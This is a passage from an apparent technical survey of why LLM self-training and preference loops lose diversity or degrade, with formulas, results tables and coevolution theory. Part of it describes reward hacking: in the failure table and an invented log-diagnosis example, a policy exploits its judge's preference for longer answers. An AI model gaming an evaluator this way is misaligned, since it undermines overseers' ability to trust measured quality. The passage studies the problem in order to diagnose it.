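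*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) uses several measures of diversity for problems. Self-BLEU measures how much the word sequences in each problem overlap with those in the others. The novelty rate is the share of problems whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are far enough from those of every problem in earlier rounds. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct problem types. A hundred copies of one problem score 1, and fifty copies each of two problems with nothing in common score 2.

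Different wording can hide that questions repeat the same mathematics. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives three questions that its proposer wrote in different rounds, all asking for the number of ways to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. One starts with "Find the number of ways" and the others with "How many ways". The questions in another group all ask for the smallest $n$ such that $n$, $n+1$ and $n+2$ are divisible by three given numbers, and differ only in those numbers.

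A diversity measure from coevolution research seems suitable for stored checkpoints. Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, grouped candidates by the exact set of problems they solved and calculated the entropy of the group sizes. If three of four checkpoints solve the same problems and the fourth solves a different set, the entropy is 0.56 nats, equivalent to about 1.8 different checkpoints. With thousands of problems, no two checkpoints would match exactly, so developers would have to group similar ones.

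### Why selection narrows a policy

A small majority preference can compound over rounds, and so can a judge's small bias towards a familiar style. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the latest checkpoint as the reference, each ideal round multiplies the odds of A by about 1.49. A's share rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 77% after three and 98% after ten.

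Scoring answers by win rate doesn't stop this. If the judge prefers A to B with probability $p$ and the policy gives only these two answers, their win rates against the policy differ by

$$w_A - w_B = \big(\tfrac12\pi_A + p\,\pi_B\big) - \big((1-p)\pi_A + \tfrac12\pi_B\big) = p - \tfrac12$$

The gap is the same whether A makes up 50% or 99% of the answers, so B gains nothing from becoming rare.

#### Preference collapse

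Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They argue that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. From the formula for the optimal policy, the odds of two answers satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

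A policy that matched people's preferences would have odds of $p/(1-p)$. The formula gives these odds when the reference model is evenly balanced and $\beta = 1$, but not in general. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference, a 70% preference becomes odds of about 4,800 to 1.

If the evaluator is indifferent, $p$ is one half and the last term disappears, so the policy keeps the reference model's imbalance. A model that starts out recommending coffee over tea nine times in ten will keep doing so, even if people like both equally.

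*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes preference collapse to removing the KL penalty, which is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero in the formula. Keeping the penalty slows the collapse but also passes on the reference model's bias.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y \mid x)$, which rewards spreading probability over more answers. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which matches the preferences exactly. In practice, they apply the bonus only to answers that resemble natural language. Compared with standard training, their method reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT 1.3B. The method targets this divergence, so the reduction doesn't show that users liked the answers more. Matching preferences is also the wrong goal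 for factual questions, where a 30% minority may be mistaken.

#### Coin-flip comparisons

An indifferent evaluator that must choose a winner will choose at random. To see what this does to variety, take the ideal self-play update with a general score $A(y)$ in place of the win rate. For small $\eta$, each probability changes by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(A(y)-\bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average score. Substituting this into the entropy of the whole answer gives

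$$\Delta\mathcal{H} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when more probable answers tend to score higher. If the scores are random, their covariance with the answers' probabilities is zero on average, so entropy should stay constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives the same prediction for reinforcement learning with random rewards.

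The approximation holds only for small steps. Suppose a policy gives two kinds of answer equally often, and a comparison decided by a coin flip shifts their log-odds by 1 toward the winner. The split becomes 73 to 27, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.58 nats, whichever kind wins. After nine independent comparisons, about half of all prompts would have a split of 95 to 5 or more extreme. Biologists call the equivalent process genetic drift, in which chance alone removes variants from a small population.

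Both kinds of answer would still be equally common overall, so a measure that pools answers from many prompts would not detect the loss. Drift should be smaller than this in real training, because a network that generalises across prompts will partly average out contradictory labels.

The recent research on loss of diversity comes from reinforcement learning, where details of the algorithm also affect entropy. Common algorithms clip each update, limiting how far it can raise or lower a token's probability. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it. If the limit on increases has the larger effect, a policy's outputs can become less varied even when rewards are random.

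*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) predicts that methods which weight successes more heavily than failures reduce the probability of rare tokens until the policy gets each problem either always right or always wrong, leaving no training signal. Balanced methods should lose entropy slowly, while methods that weight failures more heavily should gain it.

Adding the same amount to every answer's score can change entropy, even though it favors no answer over another. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) finds that this happens when the model generating the answers is more or less concentrated than the policy being trained. It reports that setting the net score to zero delayed but did not prevent an explosion in entropy. DPO should not be affected by this, because adding a constant to both rewards leaves their difference unchanged.

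Entropy can fall quickly during training. Dineen and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers, and its average token entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.10 in 100 steps. Because the reward favored correct answers, this result doesn't show that random labels would also narrow a policy. An experiment could test this for preference loops by running DPO with coin-flip labels and tracking the entropy of answers to each prompt separately.

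### R-Diverse

Loops with a proposer and a solver can also run out of different problems. R-Zero rewards problems that the solver gets right about half the time, and it penalises similar problems to try to prevent this loss of variety. It groups the problems in each batch by word overlap, and each problem's penalty is its group's share of the batch.

Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training while repetition rose. They attribute the mismatch to two "diversity illusions":

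- In the local illusion, questions differ from others in the same batch but repeat questions from earlier rounds.
- In the surface illusion, questions have different wording but require nearly the same reasoning.

To measure recurrence, GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% under R-Zero. These levels are probably inflated, because the prompt told GPT-4o to count questions that used the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The store of old questions also grows each round, so close matches become easier to find even if the proposer hasn't changed. Under R-Diverse, the share fell from 59% to 53% despite the same growth.

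Li and colleagues describe the recurrence as cycling between question types. The duplicate rate doesn't establish this, because it would also rise if the proposer kept writing the same types throughout.

#### A memory and a measure of skill

The remedy for the local illusion is a memory bank of past questions, a kind of archive that the proposer has to avoid. Let $s_{\max}$ be a new question's highest similarity to any stored question and $s_{\text{mean}}$ its average similarity to all of them. The penalty is

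$$P = \tfrac12\,[\,s_{\max} - 0.5\,]_+ + \tfrac12\,[\,s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25\,]_+$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise. A question with a highest similarity of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 gets a penalty of 0.2. The largest possible reward for difficulty is 0.5 on this scale, so the penalty is substantial. The highest similarity discourages direct copies, and the average pushes the proposer away from topics it has already covered heavily. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training data, so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

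To address the surface illusion, Li and colleagues changed how they measure similarity. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that would solve it, using generic variable names instead of words like "apples" or "rabbits". A second model converts each function into an embedding, and the cosine between two embeddings gives the similarity of the questions. The "MATHEMATICS" questions should then look almost identical.

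#### Gains over five rounds

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3 4B, R-Zero | Qwen3 4B, R-Diverse | Qwen3 8B, R-Zero | Qwen3 8B, R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Three rounds | 49.1 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| Five rounds | 42.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse had only a small lead over R-Zero. Most of the difference on the 4B model came later, when R-Zero lost nearly all of its gains while R-Diverse kept improving. With three general reasoning benchmarks included, R-Diverse's five-round averages were 36.7 and 40.8, about 2 points above R-Zero's best.

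On the 4B model, removing the whole memory component lowered the mathematics average by 3.0 points, and removing the skill measure lowered it by 2.1. Removing either the highest-similarity or the average-similarity term lowered it by about 2.0, and removing the old questions from the solver's training lowered it by 1.4.

The problems stayed at the right difficulty even with the added variety. When Li and colleagues tested each solver on questions written for it and graded its answers against GPT-4o's, it got between 47% and 51% right in every round.

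The results tables don't include the spread across repeated runs, and some of the benchmarks are noisy. The 4B model's scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, were 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 over the five rounds. R-Zero's collapse is probably too large for noise to explain fully, but differences of a point or two could easily be chance. The method also needs questions that a program can represent, so it may not work for essays or advice.

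### Vocabulary dropout

Dineen and colleagues found an earlier loss of variety in the same kind of loop. Their baseline proposer's output narrowed almost entirely between the first and second rounds. The average share of solver attempts that agreed on an answer rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with Qwen3 4B and from 0.71 to 0.92 with Qwen3 8B. In this loop, a question with a share above 0.7 counts as too easy to train on.

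The Vendi score, the proposer's entropy and epiplexity (an estimate of how much learnable structure the questions contain) also settled by the second round. Self-BLEU and the novelty rate stayed flat throughout, so a developer who tracked only those two would have seen no change. The novelty rate uses embeddings, so going beyond word overlap isn't always enough to detect the change.

#### Blocking random tokens

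Vocabulary dropout makes it harder for the proposer to rely on a fixed template:

1. For each batch, block a random 15% or 25% of the tokens in the vocabulary, apart from those needed for formatting.
2. Set the probability of every blocked token to zero, so the proposer has to write its questions with the rest.
3. Draw a new set of blocked tokens for the next batch.

Dineen and colleagues block tokens both while training the proposer and while it writes problems for the solver. With 25% of tokens blocked, a template that needs ten particular tokens is available in only about 6% of batches. The proposer can work around any one blocked token, but no single substitute will always be available.

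The proposers used 36% to 52% more distinct tokens than the baseline, even though fewer tokens were available at any one time. Self-BLEU fell by about half, epiplexity was about 35% higher, and the Vendi score rose by about 15 effective question types.

#### Results on two model sizes

The table shows the solver's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, over three runs.

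| Proposer's training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training of either model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| Baseline loop | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% of tokens blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |
| 25% blocked, only while training the proposer | 37.4 | 41.8 |
| 25% blocked, only while writing problems | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| KL-Cov | 37.0 | 41.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 38.7 | 41.5 |

KL-Cov and Clip-Cov control entropy by restraining updates on the tokens whose probability and score covary most, as the covariance formula suggests. They helped the 8B model but barely changed the length and structure of the questions.

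The 4.4-point gain on the 8B model is less reliable than it looks. More than 80% of it comes from the AMC and AIME competition benchmarks, which have few questions. On AMC, the baseline's standard error was 7.7 points. Accuracy on MATH500, a larger test, was 1.8 points lower than the baseline's.

A separate experiment supports the idea that the vocabulary dropout problems were themselves better. Dineen and colleagues took the problems from the last round of the 8B loops, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Average accuracy was 41.3% with the vocabulary dropout problems, 39.4% with KL-Cov's and 38.2% with the baseline's.

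Variety may not be the reason for this advantage. In the last round, the 8B proposer with 25% of tokens blocked produced 325 problems that were both correct and suitably difficult, compared with 163 for the baseline, so the solver may simply have benefited from more usable problems. At 4B, the two proposers produced about the same number (269 and 275). The proposer with blocked tokens still produced more varied problems, but its solver did worse. Dineen and colleagues suggest that blocking a quarter of the vocabulary may be too disruptive for a smaller model.

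Blocking tokens also made the proposer's stated answers less reliable. By the last round, about 32% were correct, compared with 38% for the baseline. When an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver, vocabulary dropout lowered the solver's average by 1.4 points.

### Coevolutionary remedies

Evolutionary algorithms lose variety when one good candidate's descendants take over the population. Coevolution researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how candidates earn credit, which opponents they meet and where they compete.

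#### Competitive fitness sharing

Competitive fitness sharing, from Rosin and Belew (1995), in *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution*, divides the credit for passing a test among all the candidates that pass it. If $X_i$ is the set of tests that candidate $i$ passes and $N_j$ is the number of candidates that pass test $j$, the shared score is

$$F_i = \sum_{j \in X_i} \frac{1}{N_j}$$

Suppose four answers each pass tests 1 to 3, and a fifth passes only test 4.

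| | Tests passed | Plain score | Shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four similar answers | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | $\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac14 = 0.75$ |
| The fifth answer | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With plain scores, selection would remove the only answer that passes test 4. With shared scores, that answer ranks first, but its advantage shrinks as it spreads. Together, the answers that pass tests 1 to 3 always earn 3 points, and those that pass test 4 earn 1. If each answer's number of offspring is proportional to its score, the population settles at three quarters answers that pass tests 1 to 3 and one quarter answers that pass test 4.

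If an answer that passed all four tests were added to the original five, it would score 1.1, compared with 0.6 for each common answer and 0.5 for the specialist. Sharing therefore rewards generalists if the search can find them, but in Cartlidge and Bullock's experiment the search never found one.

A preference loop can't apply this rule directly by taking the answer with the highest shared score as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, because that would train the policy to prefer an answer that fails three tests over one that passes three. A population can keep both answers, but a DPO pair must mark one as rejected. It would make more sense to use shared scores to select several chosen answers per prompt and pair each with an answer that passes almost no tests. The judge would also have to be reliable, since one mistaken pass on a test that no other answer passes would earn an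 answer a full point.

#### Shared sampling

Shared sampling, also from Rosin and Belew, applies a similar idea to choosing opponents. It first picks the opponent with the most wins in the previous generation, then one that does well against the candidates the first couldn't beat, and so on.

If the five answers in the table were potential opponents and the tests were candidates to beat, shared sampling would pick one of the four similar answers and then the fifth. A random sample of two would include the fifth only 40% of the time.

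Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, tested fitness sharing and shared sampling on small Go boards. With both methods and a hall of fame, their networks took an average of 7 generations to beat the program gnugo. The average rose to 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing. The paper doesn't give the number of runs or their spread, and gnugo was a weak opponent on such small boards.

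#### Spatially separated populations

Another approach is to place the population on a grid and let candidates compete only with their neighbours, as Hillis did. A successful candidate then takes many generations to spread, which gives others time to improve.

In *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, Pagie and Mitchell evolved rules for deciding whether a 149-bit string has more ones than zeros. Each site on a 30 by 30 grid held one rule and one test string. A rule's score depended on the nine nearest strings, while a string's score depended only on the rule at its own site.

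When the strings evolved too, 86 of 100 runs found a high-quality strategy, compared with 2 of 100 when a fixed procedure generated the strings. In a third version, only the proportion of ones in each string could evolve, and 23 runs succeeded. This suggests that much of the benefit came from strings with patterns that exploited particular weaknesses. But the best rules from the third version were slightly more accurate, perhaps because they had been tested on more typical strings.

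All three versions used the grid, so these figures show the benefit of evolving tests, not of separation. The evidence for separation comes from earlier work that Pagie and Mitchell describe, in which a population oscillated when it was continually mixed but produced good solutions when left in place. Pagie and Mitchell also found a wider range of strategies in their coevolving populations, but they say it is unclear whether this variety caused the success.

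Williams varied these features separately. His candidates were formulas placed on a 50 by 50 grid, and each had to match a target function at 676 points.

| How formulas earned their scores | Successful runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nine neighbouring problems that evolved | 39 |
| All 2,500 evolving problems on the grid | 26 |
| Nine random problems | 7 |
| All 676 problems, with shared credit | 6 |
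| All 676 problems, with equal credit | 0 |

Both coevolving versions kept the formulas and problems on the grid, but scoring formulas only on nearby problems still helped. Shared credit kept the population fairly varied but rarely led to success, so Williams concludes that high diversity isn't enough. How much shared credit helps may depend on the task. In other experiments, on the bit-string problem, it accounted for most of the improvement when combined with evolving tests.

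A single policy can't separate its answers in this way, because the same weights produce all of them. Developers could instead train several adapters on one base model and have each compete mainly with its neighbours, occasionally copying a successful one. This would take several times as much compute as an ordinary loop, and developers would still have to choose one adapter or combine them at the end.

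### Diversity-seeking pair selection

A simpler way to preserve variety in preference training is to change which answers go into each pair. Diverse Preference Optimization (Lanchantin et al., 2025) uses the most unusual high-scoring answer as the chosen one and the most typical low-scoring answer as the rejected one.

Suppose the prompt asks for a drink, and the policy gives six answers. Four suggest coffee and score from 4.0 to 4.2, one suggests tea and scores 3.9, and one suggests seawater and scores 1. Ordinary selection pairs coffee as the preferred answer with seawater as the rejected one. If any score above 3.5 counts as good, diversity-seeking selection prefers tea instead and still rejects seawater. Training on that pair makes the policy more likely to suggest tea, without treating coffee as a bad answer.

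This rule needs a measure of how unusual each answer is, so it can reward odd wording instead of a real difference in content. Competitive fitness sharing avoids this because an unusual answer gains only by passing a test that few others pass. But it needs several tests for each prompt, whereas pair selection can work with a single score.

Favouring unusual answers also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Suppose 90% of answers are good and typical, 5% are good and unusual, and 5% are bad and unusual. If the judge passes all the good answers and a fifth of the bad ones, only about 1% of the answers that pass are bad, but one in six of the unusual answers that pass is bad.

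*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds a preference for novelty to training on the policy's own majority answers. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that among policies that give only correct solutions, its objective favours those that use every kind of correct solution. The method uses reinforcement learning rather than pair selection, but it has the same aim.

| Remedy | What it keeps varied | Tested on language models? |
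|---|---|---|
| Bonus for spreading probability | Answers to one prompt | Yes |
| Diversity-seeking pairs | Answers to one prompt | Yes |
| Memory of past problems, compared by skill | Problems and skills | Yes, in proposer-solver loops |
| Vocabulary dropout | Problems | Yes, in proposer-solver loops |
| Competitive fitness sharing | Candidates with unusual strengths | Apparently not in preference loops |
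| Shared sampling | Opponents, including stored checkpoints | Apparently not in preference loops |
| Spatial separation | The whole population | Apparently not in preference loops |

Of the untested methods, shared sampling would probably take the least work to try. A developer who already stores old checkpoints' answers could choose opponents that each beat different answers produced by the current policy, instead of sampling opponents at random. Comparing the two approaches would be most informative in a long loop, where many stored checkpoints are nearly identical.

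## What coevolution predicts, and how rival explanations compare

Coevolution research implies that a preference loop with a particular property should fail in a particular way, usually after a warning sign appears in its logs. It doesn't imply that every preference loop will fail.

| If the loop has this property | Expect this failure | Look first for | Try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most answers to a prompt tie | Disengagement, so training stalls | Fewer prompts that yield a pair; loss on held-out pairs near 0.693 | Problems the policy solves about half the time; finer scores; more answers per prompt |
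| The judge's circular preferences persist when it repeats the comparisons | Cycling | A type of answer fades and then returns on the same prompts | A penalty towards a fixed policy; averaging over rounds; look-ahead steps |
| The evaluator is fixed and omits or misjudges something | Overspecialisation or reward hacking | The evaluator's scores rise while a held-out judge's scores fall | New criteria; fresh outside comparisons; an earlier checkpoint |
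| The evaluator shares the policy's weights and gets no outside labels | A stalled or drifting judge | Falling accuracy on the latest answers, or on a fixed labelled set | Outside labels; training the judge |
| Opponents or prompts change, and nothing from past rounds returns | Forgetting | New failures on tests that earlier checkpoints passed | Stored opponents; old prompts mixed into each round |
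| The prompts cover few skills, or a proposer repeats itself | Loss of diversity | The same methods recur under different wording | A memory of past problems, as in R-Diverse; vocabulary dropout |

Each prediction applies only when its whole condition is met. For example, a loop without memory shouldn't forget much if every round uses the same prompts and a fixed evaluator, because each round still tests the old abilities. The predictions can also turn out to be wrong. If the share of prompts yielding a pair fell from 80% to 10% and the policy kept improving at the same rate, ties would not be limiting that loop.

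### Diagnosing a loop from its logs

Suppose a developer runs a self-judging loop for five rounds. The policy writes four answers per prompt and scores them itself. A held-out judge from another model family compares answers on 2,000 prompts not used in training. The numbers below are invented.

| Reading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against previous checkpoint, own judge | 63% | 60% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
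| Wins against starting model, held-out judge | 61% | 67% | 68% | 64% | 59% |
| Prompts that yield a pair | 84% | 78% | 73% | 70% | 68% |
| Training pairs whose order the held-out judge confirms | 73% | 69% | 62% | 56% | 52% |
| Own judge's accuracy on 1,000 fixed labelled pairs | 71% | 72% | 71% | 71% | 70% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 310 | 350 | 430 | 540 | 680 |
| Different methods among 16 answers | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
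| Circular triples that persist on repetition | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The second row shows that quality peaked around round three and then fell by 9 points, far more than sampling error would explain, even though the first row looks like steady progress.

Two thirds of prompts still yield a pair, so exact ties aren't the cause. But by round five the held-out judge agrees with only 52% of those preferences, so noise might be breaking ties between equally good answers. That would explain why quality stops improving, but not why it steadily declines while answers double in length.

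Sorting the round-five pairs by length separates these two possibilities. Suppose the chosen answer is at least a fifth longer in 60% of the pairs, and the held-out judge agrees with the choice in 44% of those pairs and 64% of the rest. The longer answers are then slightly worse on average than the ones they beat, so the policy's judge has a harmful preference for length.

The judge hasn't drifted, because its accuracy on the fixed pairs has barely changed. It had this bias from the start, and the policy learned to exploit it. Cycling is unlikely because there are so few stable circular triples, and the developer could confirm this by checking that no early type of answer has returned. Loss of diversity is harder to rule out, because its effects could be delayed even though most of it happened while quality was still rising.

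The best explanation is therefore reward hacking. To test this, the developer could restart from the second checkpoint and train only on pairs whose two answers are similar in length. If the held-out judge then agrees on more pairs and the win rate keeps rising, the explanation is probably right. If agreement still falls, the judge probably can't tell the newer answers apart.

Developers need to check separately for forgetting on individual problems, and this check is easy to get wrong. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem at temperature zero. The model appeared to forget how to solve 9 problems and learn how to solve 6 others. Much of this difference came from processing requests in batches, which can change the output even at temperature zero. Developers should therefore repeat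 the evaluation on a frozen model and count as forgetting only the trained model's losses in excess of the frozen model's.

### What coevolution theory can prove

Most of these predictions come from experiments. Theorists have proved narrower results about when a coevolutionary algorithm keeps a good solution, how long it takes to find one, and whether some algorithms are better than others on average.

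#### Keeping an equilibrium

Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, study two populations of $\lambda$ individuals each, which form $\lambda^2$ possible pairings. They call an algorithm $\gamma$-stable if, whenever at least a share $\gamma$ of the pairings are at the equilibrium, the chance that the share falls to $\gamma$ or below within $e^{\delta\lambda}$ generations is at most $e^{-\delta\lambda}$, for some $\delta > 0$ that doesn't depend on $\lambda$. When the populations are large, a $\gamma$-stable algorithm almost never loses the equilibrium in a run of practical length.

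Stability depends on $q$, the probability that mutation leaves both members of a selected pair unchanged. One algorithm they analyse draws two pairs at random, each with one individual from either population. It keeps the first pair if each member does at least as well against its partner as its rival from the second pair would, and otherwise keeps the second pair. If the game has a single strict equilibrium, where either side does worse by changing alone, the algorithm is stable whenever

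$$q > \frac{1}{(3\sqrt\gamma - 2\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, mutation has to leave at least 79.5% of pairs unchanged, which means about 89% of individuals. On long bit strings, an algorithm that chooses between two candidates on each side cannot be stable if $q$ is below 66.7%. Between these limits, the outcome depends on the game.

Stronger selection allows more mutation. If the algorithm instead picks the best of ten candidates, judging each by its worst result against ten opponents, the threshold in a zero-sum game falls to just over 50%. In tests on three games with populations of 10,000, the boundary between stable and unstable runs fell between the theoretical limits. However, the general guarantees don't cover an equilibrium that has just appeared in one individual on each side.

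#### Finding an equilibrium

Lehre and Lin (2025), in *Towards Runtime Analysis of Population-Based Co-evolutionary Algorithms*, analyse a version of the numbers game in which a solver passes a test if its string has at least as many ones as the test's string. Algorithms that keep only one solver and one test almost certainly need a number of steps exponential in the string length to find the optimum. An algorithm with large populations and little mutation finds it in polynomial time with high probability.

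The single pair fails because each contest gives only a win or a loss. Many different solvers and tests get the same result, so selection has no basis for favoring improvements. A population contains opponents at several levels, which can distinguish candidates that tie against one opponent.

At this game's optimum, every test loses to the perfect solver, which causes the asymmetrical disengagement that Cartlidge warned about. The equilibrium is therefore not strict, so the stability thresholds above don't apply to it.

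#### Free lunches

The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, every search algorithm that never repeats a trial performs equally well. Wolpert and Macready prove in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* that this isn't true of self-play that produces a champion to face later opponents.

In the smallest example, a player has two moves, an opponent has two replies, and each combination has a payoff of ½ or 1. Suppose that in training, move 1 got ½ and move 2 got 1 against the same reply. A single low payoff limits a move's worst case, so move 1's worst payoff must be ½. Move 2's worst payoff is equally likely to be ½ or 1, so its expected value is ¾. Move 2 is therefore the better choice on average over all the games consistent with these results.

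The choice of training games also affects the champion's performance. With ten moves, ten replies to each, and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Wolpert and Macready's formulas give the champion an expected worst payoff of 0.091 without training, 0.100 after trying one reply to every move, and 0.123 after trying every reply to one move. All three payoffs are low. Service and Tauritz, in *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, later found another free lunch by comparing algorithms according to the kind of solution they seek.

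This supports testing a few promising checkpoints thoroughly in preference loops, but only if the developer cares about worst-case results. Wolpert and Macready find that the original theorem still holds when there is no champion, as in biological coevolution.

#### Assumptions that language models break

Most of the assumptions behind these theorems don't hold for preference loops. The stability result depends on a known probability that an individual is copied unchanged. A gradient update has no equivalent, because it shifts the probabilities of many answers at once. The payoffs in the theorems are also exact and constant, whereas a judge makes random errors and may drift.

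The same answer can be worded equally well in many ways, so a single strict equilibrium is unrealistic for language. Benford and Lehre allow a set of equivalent strategies instead, but this raises the required $q$ from 79.5% to 96.5% for the pair-selection algorithm with $\gamma = 0.5$. The runtime result assumes that large populations of individuals mutate independently, and the free-lunch result gives equal weight to every possible game, including games unlike any language task.

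Developers therefore can't use the theorems to choose a learning rate or a number of rounds. But selection probably still needs to outweigh random change in preference training, so a loop with unreliable labels and large updates should have trouble keeping a good policy even after finding one.

### The generation-verification gap

Three other explanations of why loops stall or degrade make little or no use of changing opponents. One is that a model improves only while it is better at recognising good answers than at writing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

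$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_{\text{filtered}}) - J(\pi)$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the average quality of the policy's answers and $J(\pi_{\text{filtered}})$ is the average quality after the judge has removed or downweighted those it considers bad. Training on the filtered answers can then turn this gap into an improvement in the policy.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, a gap of 10 points. If the policy reaches 90% accuracy and the judge stays the same, filtering raises accuracy only to 93%. If the judge also accepts 90% of the remaining errors, the gap is zero and the loop stalls, even though a tenth of the answers are still wrong.

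Song and colleagues tested this with Qwen 1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. Some of the first-round gain in accuracy came from learning the required answer format, so the gain overstated what self-judging had achieved.

The gap also varied by task. On factual questions, it was below one percentage point for every Qwen 2 model tested, probably because a model that can't answer a factual question can't verify an answer to it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest Qwen 2 model had a useful gap, with filtering raising its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but the smaller models couldn't check them reliably.

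*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a model of the training curve. Let $U_s$ be the policy's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the ones it selects as best. Both fall at rates proportional to a function of the gap between them, but $U_s$ falls faster, so the gap closes exponentially. If $U_s$ starts at 10, $U_v$ starts at 8, and $U_s$ falls three times as fast, both end at 7 in the simplest version. A larger initial gap leads to a better final policy.

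Sun and colleagues found that measured uncertainties followed the predicted exponential curves, and that limited outside verification helped about equally at any stage of training. But they measured uncertainty, so a policy could follow the curve while growing more confident in wrong answers.

The latest evidence suggests that the judge often limits a loop. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to write better answers doesn't improve its checking to the same extent, but training it to check answers does improve the answers it writes. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback from a trained verifier raised a policy's performance 30% beyond where ordinary reinforcement learning plateaued.

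The policy also needs to be competent at the start. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model improved only from 7.8% to 8.4% on logic puzzles, while a 4-billion-parameter model improved by 31% in relative terms. The paper estimates that self-checking on this task becomes useful at about 30% initial accuracy. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the gap as far from universal, because it depends on the problem's difficulty and both models' abilities.

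### Sharpening

A second explanation is that self-training concentrates probability on good answers the model could already produce. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) calls this sharpening. A model can't gain new information from its own outputs, but it may assign its highest probability to a good answer that ordinary sampling seldom finds, and training makes that answer easier to get.

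Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. They prove that fine-tuning on these selected answers works well if the starting model gives good answers enough probability, and that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can sometimes work without this condition. The guarantees for self-rewarding use the same log-probability reward over many rounds.

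Sharpening has a recognisable effect on pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose half of the problems are moderately hard and the rest are harder, and the starting model solves them 5% and 2% of the time, respectively. Training raises the first rate to 40% and lowers the second to 0.2%.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
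| 8 | 24% | 50% |
| 64 | 84% | 56% |

In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on short text-transforming programs it had written itself. In all four runs, the trained model did far better than the original with 8 attempts but solved fewer problems with 64. An exact checker selected the programs for training, so a faulty judge can't explain this crossover. In one run, the gain on easier problems fell from 6.4 points to 2.3, but the gain on harder ones was 3.2 and then 3.9, so the slowdown wasn't uniform.

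*Phantom Gains* also compares self-training with training on a stronger model's answers. Of the 22 competition problems that the starting model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on the stronger model's answers improved between 8 and 11, while three forms of self-training improved at most 2. For the ten problems that the starting model never solved, the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the result mainly applies to problems that the model already solved occasionally.

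The strongest counterexample is ProRL, a much longer reinforcement learning run. Strozzi cites its finding that the trained model solved problems the starting model failed on every attempt. Sharpening may therefore describe short loops better than long ones with more exploration.

### Model collapse

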